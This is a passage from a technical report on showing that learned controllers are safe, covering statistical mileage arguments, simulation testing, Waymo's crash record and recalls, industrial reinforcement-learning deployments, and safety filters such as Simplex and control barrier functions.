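After n miles without a death, the least favourable set places all the remaining doubt at the limit p that the developer wants to prove. The confidence that the car is better than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives approximately

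n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before road testing that the car's death rate is no higher than ε needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who is 50 percent confident needs about 273 million, almost the same as in the classical calculation, and one who is already 95 percent confident needs none.

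So the test requires fewer miles only because the assessor already had some confidence that the car was safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The history of similar systems could also help by showing how many that passed the same checks later turned out to be safe, but that history is short for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

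Retraining can cancel the saving in miles. Suppose version A of a car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer wants to install version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, B needs about 19 million. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than A did. B can need more miles because the assessor started with a strong belief that A met the ambitious target, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

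Deaths during testing also mean that the conservative method requires more miles than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting a death rate 20 percent lower than human drivers' takes 5 billion miles with the classical calculation and 79 billion with the conservative one, even with the 90 percent starting confidence.

The quality of the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its planned movement or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a basic log may record only that it failed, not which kind of failure it was. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still end up dangerously overconfident. Once the monitor has braked,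 even a detailed log can't record what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to model that outcome, so part of the evidence from real roads depends on simulation.

### Counting smaller accidents

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so testers can measure crash rates much sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made this point in reply to Kalra and Paddock's results, adding that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone, whoever is driving. By Bishop's estimate, measuring crash rates would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions, equally often, as the human drivers they are compared with.

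The reply also assumes that a crash is equally likely to be fatal whether a human or the policy is driving. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. A policy that has half as many crashes per mile, each three times as likely to kill, would cause 50 percent more deaths per mile. This is plausible because an attentive policy may avoid most of the low-speed bumps that distracted people cause, but may not brake at all if it fails to recognise a pedestrian. Crash counts are good evidence about crashes and useful evidence about injuries, but estimating deaths from them requires the policy's own ratio of crashes to deaths, which can only be confirmed by observing deaths.

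ISO 21448 contains a more careful version of the idea. Betschinske and colleagues describe how it breaks a rate of harm into the rate of some hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, and the probabilities that the behaviour leads to harm:

rate of harm = rate of the behaviour × P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)

If a car is close behind in one of every ten needless brakings, one in five of those drivers cannot avoid a collision, and half of the collisions are severe, then one needless braking in 100 causes serious harm. A tester can therefore allow 100 times as many needless brakings as serious collisions, which makes the test 100 times shorter. But those three probabilities may depend on how the tested car drives. A policy that tends to brake in dense traffic will have someone close behind it more often than the average driver does.

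Engineers can also divide the system into parts and test each one separately. If a system fails only when two independent channels both fail, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, both should rarely fail in the same hour, and testers can check each channel in about 300,000 hours. Butler and Finelli object that independence is itself a claim about very rare events. To confirm by testing that the channels almost never fail together, engineers would have to run the same long test of the whole system that they had hoped to avoid. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening road tests, including this one, and found that none could fully replace road testing.

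### Making dangerous traffic common

Simulation can shorten the wait by making dangerous situations happen more often and then correcting for it. Let x be a traffic situation, p(x) its probability in ordinary driving, and q(x) its probability in the test. The failure rate in ordinary driving is then

P(fail) = E_q[ 1(fail) · p(x)/q(x) ],

where 1(fail) equals 1 if the policy fails in that situation and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The average runs over the test situations, and each failure counts for less the more the test has exaggerated how often its situation occurs.

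For example, if another car cuts in sharply on one in 10,000 ordinary drives, and the policy crashes in one in 100 of those cases, ordinary simulation would produce one crash per million drives. If the test makes the other car cut in on half the drives, the policy crashes once in 200 drives. Weighting each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 gives a crash rate of 0.0002/200, which is again one in a million. The tester gets the same answer about 5,000 times sooner.

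In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. Dangerous moments are so rare that an ordinary learner hardly ever encounters one, so they trained only on moments when a crash was possible. In one experiment, they discarded 99.3 percent of the steps. On a simulated two-lane highway, crashes became about 20,000 times as common, and the number of tests needed for a given precision fell from 190 million to about 91,000. Across all their experiments, the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. They also drove a real car on test tracks while it reacted to simulated traffic.

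Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average matches what ordinary simulated traffic would give. The match to real traffic depends on p(x), which comes from recorded driving. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is three times the estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

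Liu and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, have since turned the method into a proposed independent test. One part is like a driving exam with set manoeuvres, and the other estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both parts to Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system. The system showed 6 of the 14 required skills, and its estimated crash rate in simulation was 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate.

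The test clearly identified an unsafe system and revealed dangerous situations nobody had known about. But driving on an ordinary test track would reveal a rate of one crash every 330 miles within days. The result is therefore little evidence that the method could distinguish a car slightly safer than a human driver from one slightly less safe, which is the comparison a regulator would need.

### Finding failures and counting them

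Many simulated tests look for failures without trying to measure how often they would happen. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes such a search on a commercial driverless-truck system. Random simulation had found no failures, but two search methods found some, and a statistical summary helped show what those failures had in common.

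Searching for failures is an excellent way to find faults to repair. If a fault shows up in one ordinary situation out of a million, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, while a search that hits it once in 100 attempts is almost certain to find it within 1,000 tests. But the number of failures found also depends on how thorough and well designed the search is, so 40 failures could come from a dangerous truck or from a thorough search of a fairly safe one.

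Repairing the faults may not make the vehicle much safer either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM programs in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search could remove hundreds of such faults and miss the one that causes a failure every five years. Random driving is more likely to find that one first, because it encounters each fault as often as users would. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since it may have tested the wrong scenarios.

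The same 2025 paper explains why a modest amount of real driving cannot show that a simulator gets rare failures right. The difference between a simulated estimate and a real one comes from chance variation in each sample and from the simulator's own bias. More data reduces only the chance variation. The comparison works for frequent events. In the paper's made-up example, the simulator fails the check because it produces 45 near-misses in 2,000 situations, while real driving produces 17 in 500. But 500 real situations would almost certainly include no deaths, so a good simulator and one that is far too optimistic would both appear to match reality.

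### What a proof can cover

A proof about a neural network covers every input in a defined range, even when there are infinitely many and testing could only sample them. For example, a tiny network might set the braking force to max(0, 2v − d), where v is the speed and d is the distance to an obstacle. For every speed from 20 to 25 and every distance from 10 to 20, the force is at least 2 × 20 − 20 = 20.

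Real networks chain together thousands or millions of such units, and tracking them all is difficult. The quick method calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit separately, which loses information about how the units are related. For example, if a network subtracts a signal between 0 and 1 from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but separate bounds show only that it lies between −1 and 1. The exact method considers whether each unit is on or off, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-hard, but they also proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Later tools handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether a network classifies an image the same way after slight changes to it.

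Faster computers and better provers will extend these limits, but someone must still specify what to prove. The aircraft networks take a few physical quantities as input, such as distance and speed, so engineers could write down exactly when the networks should advise a turn. A car's cameras produce millions of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian.

A proof that a machine stays safe over time also needs equations for the physical system being controlled, because the controller's actions affect its later inputs. The proof applies to the system those equations describe, so if they contain errors, it may not hold for the real machine. Proofs about conventional controllers have the same limitation, but their engineers can more often specify what each part should do. The learned policies best suited to proof are small ones that use a few measurements,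 like the one that holds a plasma's height by setting a single voltage. For a policy that drives from camera images, a proof can cover particular components or a simple backup controller, but it cannot replace an estimate of how often the car will hit someone.

### Evidence that arrives after the launch

Each of these shortcuts relies on a starting belief, a ratio between crashes and deaths, a model of traffic or a set of equations, and testers would need a long record of real operation to confirm any of them. The best evidence that a policy rarely kills anyone therefore comes only after the deployment it was meant to justify.

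Aviation has the same difficulty. Strigini notes that past statistics show most large airliners have been very safe, but that regulators certifying a new type cannot be sure it will be too. They accept new types largely because of how manufacturers design and check them, and because of decades of experience with similar aircraft.

Developers can reduce the risk by expanding in stages. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a failure and nothing else is known about its safety, the n/(n + m) formula gives a 1 in 11 chance of a failure in the next million miles and a 1 in 2 chance in the next 10 million. Expanding in small steps limits how many people a hidden fault can harm before developers detect it. Bishop and other researchers have since developed a more rigorous version of this approach that also uses prior evidence, which Salako and Muhammad call confidence bootstrapping. The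 fleet stays small at first, and each safe period supports a somewhat longer prediction.

Frequent retraining makes rare failure rates harder to establish. A fleet that covers 10 million miles a month and gets a new policy every month never has more than 10 million miles on any one version. Even with no deaths, that record alone shows only that the death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to argue that the versions are similar enough to combine their records. That step is the hardest to defend because the network's weights are unreadable.

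Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in. Human drivers go on killing people while deployment is delayed, and Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured early adoption for this reason. Strigini also points out that early adoption raises an ethical question about moving risk from future road users to present ones. Unlike the passengers in an early fleet, the pedestrians around it have not agreed to take part.

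## What deployed systems have shown, on roads and in plants

Waymo probably has the largest public record of a learned controller in everyday use. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly made the same mistakes. Industrial plants have published much less, though most of what they have published is encouraging.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports in its online safety hub that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

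| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The first row is based on very few crashes. If a 95 percent reduction is 55 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. A count of three is plausible for a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, so the true reduction could be as small as 85 percent or as large as 99 percent.

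Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries.

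The advantage is smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169. These collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub's totals do not separate crashes where the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead from those where it was hit from behind, so they cannot show whether needless braking contributes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in each county. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. They then make three adjustments.

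The first is for location, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. If w_i is the share of Waymo's miles in area i and h_i is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

Σ w_i × h_i.

Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5, the rate people would average with that mix. A Waymo rate of 1 would be 80 percent below that benchmark but only 67 percent below the plain average.

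The second adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars involved in a crash, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. For the whole United States, this raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

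Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82 to about 74 percent. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

Waymo's reduction in injury rate relative to human drivers varies by city, mostly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco but 65 percent in Los Angeles.

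Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with results for 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. The company has applied the same method to the remaining miles without journal review, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who thinks the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Waymo chose that quotation, so it is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

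### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. These figures still don't show whether a Waymo car is safer than a careful driver.

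Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which could lower their injury rate because fewer people are inside to be hurt. The company points out that airbags open in empty cars too, and that airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. This addresses the concern well for injuries in general, but there are too few serious injuries to check them the same way.

Other limitations are harder to correct. The official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of its five cities gets much snow. The totals also combine many versions of the software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each.

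Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. The comparison therefore omits any collision that a Waymo car's braking causes only among the vehicles behind it.

These objections could change the percentages but are unlikely to reverse the result. Waymo's injury rate would equal the human rate only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of the published benchmark. The conclusion applies to surface streets in the cities where the cars already drive.

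Waymo reports no separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if its cars had killed nobody, the 3/n rule would allow a true rate of up to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the national rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. That national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is not the right benchmark for city streets.

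Waymo has some indirect evidence from simulation that its system would reduce deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo Driver. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulator reproduces the seconds before a crash.

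### Driving past stopped school buses

Waymo's best-known failures hardly affect these statistics, because most of them caused no crash and some happened on freeways.

American drivers must stop for a school bus while it flashes its red lights and children get on or off. After media reports about a Waymo car that failed to do so, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

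Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children were still boarding. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release, so an update to one part of the system had made another part unsafe.

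Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers noticed a rise in incidents and found the cause in October. The company installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told the regulator about five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

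The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. The immediate mistake was the assistant's, so a better driving policy might not have kept the car from passing the bus unless it also checked the assistant's answer.

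*NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) reported on 9 November that the regulator was looking into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The remedy therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the corrected software for about a year, so the later period could contain more violations even at a much lower rate. To compare the rates, the regulator would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

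### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had even more trouble with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July 2026, describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it operated the cars, including better awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

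Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. A software update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the company's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 11 November, the department barred the cars from freeways under both of Waymo's permits, one for public service and one for driverless testing,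 according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal reported that the company was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing a correction for this problem on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important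 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the closed lanes. Its low crash rate on surface streets does little to reduce concern about these incidents, because freeway traffic is faster and the people at risk include road crews working behind the cones.

### One policy in every car

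When seven cars make the same mistake on the same day, a shared fault is a likely explanation. Waymo's cars run common software, so if one handles a situation badly, the next one to arrive probably will too.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of entering a closed lane on a given night. The average is one car a night, whether or not their mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, seven or more cars will enter closed lanes on about one night in 12,000. At the other extreme, all 1,000 cars could enter on the same night, with no incidents on the other 999. The spread between good and bad nights depends on the correlation ρ between any two cars' failures:

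variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of cars and p is each car's chance of failure. With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 between failures makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. A fleet with a very low average failure rate can therefore still have days when many cars fail.

The incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area do not measure this correlation, because one poorly marked closure exposes every car that passes, and human drivers sometimes follow each other into the wrong lane too. But human drivers differ in experience and attention, so some will notice a sign that others miss. Cars running identical policies vary much less. The flooding fault in May 2026 was even more widely shared. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, and NHTSA's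 *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) gives the total as 3,791 vehicles.

A whole fleet can also receive the same correction quickly. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in twelve days in November 2025, and it could take every car off the freeways at once. Nobody can correct a bad habit in 3,000 human drivers that quickly. However, if a correction is incomplete, every car keeps the remaining fault, and updates can also spread new faults. The school-bus fault arrived in an update dated 20 August, but Waymo knew of no incident until after the update was widely installed in mid-September. Installing software on a few cars first limits the harm from common faults, but those cars may not encounter school buses often enough to reveal a rare one.

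Neither Waymo's recall notices nor the reports on the freeway ban attribute any of these failures to reinforcement learning. Waymo trains its Driver partly by reinforcement learning, and two of the notices describe software that gave one goal too much priority over another. A badly weighted reward could cause that, but so could a hand-written rule or an error in predicting what a bus will do. Under the attribution rule applied earlier to the humanoid accidents, these incidents are evidence about fleets that share software, but not about how that software was trained.

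### A distillation column run by a learned policy

The control problem at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, was narrower. Operators repeatedly adjusted two valves to control a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. They had to keep the liquid level in the tower steady and recover as much waste heat as possible without spoiling the product.

ENEOS and Yokogawa introduced the policy in stages, which Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS described in the sponsored article from Control Global. After the simulator training, engineers checked the policy's actions against plant records and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its actions or see a clear energy benefit, they trained it further. After that, it only advised the operators for six months.

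In the first long test of direct control, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy operated the valves for 35 days without an operator taking over, and all the butadiene produced met its specification. ENEOS then adopted the policy for routine production. Over the following year, it controlled the process through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material. Sakura said that it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control and cut the related carbon dioxide emissions by a similar proportion. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without any problem that he attributed to the model.

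The plant's owner presented these figures at a conference held by the system's vendor. The article does not explain how ENEOS calculated the 40 percent. The comparison is with people adjusting valves by hand, so it does not show how much a better conventional controller might have saved. The 35-day run is stronger evidence, because plant staff can easily recognise and record a takeover or a spoiled batch.

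ENEOS also kept its other protections. Fixed rules limited the policy's commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block dangerous operations, stayed active. Operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The four-year record is therefore evidence about the policy and these protections together. Judging the policy alone would require knowing how often the limits or interlocks corrected it, and Sakura gave no figure.

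### Cooling a data centre with a policy trained on logs

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on records of conventional controllers cooling two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They used no simulator because they considered an accurate one too hard to build.

Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units. The policy sets the fan speed of each unit and the opening of its chilled-water valve. The reward deducts points for the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power grows with the cube: running a fan 10 percent slower saves about 27 percent of its power. It also includes a penalty for warm air reaching the servers,

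ln(1 + e^(T − T_max)),

where T is the air temperature in degrees and T_max is the limit. The penalty is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and about 5 at five degrees above it. Each sensor's penalty is multiplied by a weight that the designers choose. This makes heat expensive but does not forbid it.

Like other methods that learn from logs, this one penalised actions that differed from the recorded ones. It also penalised actions for which a learned model of the room's temperatures gave forward and backward predictions that did not match.

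The data centre's operator let the researchers control four cooling units in a room at first, then six, and eventually all of them. During 2024, the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. Relative to the servers' consumption, the cooling units used 14 to 21 percent less energy than under their usual PID controllers. In a longer test on four units, the policy ran for 14 days and the PID controllers for the next 14. The air supplied to the servers stayed below 25°C throughout. Under the policy, the cooling units used less energy at every level of server load, and the temperature of the air leaving the servers was more uniform.

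The energy savings are plausible but probably overstated. Runs with four or six units saved 14 to 18 percent compared with PID runs in the same week. The highest savings came from runs with all the units, but these took place in autumn and were compared with PID runs in May. The policy also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further. This shifts some of the work to the chillers that cool the water, whose energy use the measure leaves out. In one room, the cooling units' consumption fell from about 4.4 to 3.4 kilowatt-hours for every 100 the servers used, a useful saving but a small part of the building's electricity.

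Zhan and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Four of the paper's authors work for Global Data Solutions, which supported the experiments and helped fund the research. The record of 2,000 hours without a violation is good for a field experiment, though by the 3/n rule it is compatible with about one violation a month.

The researchers also compared several methods on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because no violations were allowed in the data centre. Two other reinforcement learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm. Slow dynamics did not make every learned policy safe, but they made it easy to find an unsafe one on a test system, where little could go wrong.

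### Why plants have been the easier case

| | Driverless car | Distillation column | Server-room cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Several decisions a second | Operators adjusted the valves every 15 minutes | New sensor data every 2 to 5 minutes |
| What the policy controls | The whole vehicle's path and speed | Two valves, within fixed limits | Fans and water valves in up to 11 units |
| People nearby | Passengers and the public | Trained staff | Few, mostly staff |
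| Who can take over | Nobody on board; remote staff can advise | Operators, using the conventional controls | The usual PID controllers |
| Copies in use | Thousands | One | Two rooms |

The slow pace gives staff time to notice a fault and respond. But as Chernobyl showed, a slow plant can still be deadly if its controls are too weak to reverse a dangerous trend. At ENEOS, the policy's limited control probably mattered as much as the slow pace. The policy operated only two valves and could waste steam or spoil a batch, but fixed limits and separate interlocks guarded against a more serious accident.

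Plant owners can also control who comes near the equipment. Control room staff know that a policy is running and are trained to respond when it fails, while a pedestrian may not notice that an approaching car has no driver.

Handing back control was easy at ENEOS because people had done the job by hand until the policy took over. The server rooms could fall back on their PID controllers. A driverless car usually carries nobody who is ready to drive, and a remote assistant who misreads the scene can make the situation worse, as happened in Austin.

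Plant owners also chose where to use reinforcement learning. ENEOS looked for a process with a clear objective, good data and a need for improvement. A robotaxi company can choose its cities and the weather it drives in, but it cannot keep school buses, roadworks or police officers off its routes. Plants have been easier partly because engineers chose the easier processes. Learned control can still disappoint there, as it did in Darmstadt's heating network, but the result was cooler water rather than an injury.

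A plant does not automatically have any of these advantages. A policy that controlled the pressure in a reactor full of flammable gas, with no independent shutdown system, would have more in common with a driverless car than with the column in Yokkaichi.

### What a lack of published accidents does not prove

Neither the ENEOS nor the data-centre report describes an accident, but both come from people who had a successful project to present. Suppose 20 companies try a learned controller, and five abandon it after an emergency shutdown or a ruined batch. If only the other 15 publish their results, readers will see no failures.

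The number of plants is also small, and their records are hard to combine. Four good years at one column are weak evidence about another column with different valves and a different policy. A near miss stopped by an interlock may never become public, even though it would be the evidence needed to judge the policy.

Waymo's failures are much easier to see than failures in plants. US rules require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, school buses carry cameras, and other drivers film what happens on the road. Waymo also publishes the miles it drives, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Without comparable records of operating hours, takeovers and emergency shutdowns from plants, nobody can tell how much of the plants' better reputation comes from safer operation and how much from less scrutiny.

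## Safety filters, fallback controllers and the problem of a safe stop

Developers cannot show before deployment that a learned policy almost never fails. The policy is trained to maximise reward, so many developers add a simpler component to keep the machine within limits. Engineers can analyse this component by conventional methods. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this analysis gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage when developers retrain the policy every month. But safeguards hold only under certain assumptions, and they help least when those assumptions fail in the same conditions as the policy.

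### Limiting, switching and correcting

The simplest safeguard is to limit the policy's control authority, meaning how much of the plant it commands, how strongly and how fast. A clamp replaces any command outside an allowed range with the nearest allowed value. For a range from −1 to 1, it is

u = max(−1, min(1, u_policy)).

ENEOS similarly limited its policy to two valves within fixed bounds. A clamp needs no model of the plant, and engineers can test it in an afternoon. However, it ignores the plant's state, so a robot limited to half a metre per second can still walk off a loading dock. A clamp can also do harm on an unstable plant, which becomes unrecoverable once its deviation reaches U/γ, where U is the strongest correction. Halving U therefore halves the deviation from which the plant can recover.

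In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simple and trusted one stands by, and a monitor switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback controller only has to be simple, verified and able to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety.

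Choosing when to switch is the difficult part, because the monitor must act while the fallback can still recover, which may be earlier than the last moment at which the best possible controller could. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two examples. For a pole balanced on a rotating arm, they calculated a region from which the fallback was certain to bring the pole upright, and switched at its boundary. For a small rover, whose surroundings are too varied for such a calculation, they set limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. They also ran the neural network and the fallback in isolated parts of one chip, so that a late output or a hacked program on the network's side could not disable the fallback.

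The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy, as Google's walking robot did, because rapid switching can wear out the actuators. Designers can keep the fallback controller active until the plant meets a separate release condition.

A safety filter avoids the abrupt handover. It checks each command and changes it only as much as the limits require.

### Deriving the smallest safe change

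*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains the theory behind a common type of filter. Designers first describe the safe states with a function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall, h can be its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5.

The filter then needs to know how an action changes h. Suppose the plant follows the equation

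ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the state changes without any command and g describes the effect of the command u. The rate of change of h is then

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be safe, but the robot could never move towards the wall, even from the far side of the room. The filter uses a looser condition,

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

with a positive constant α. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−αt}, so a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

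At each step, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

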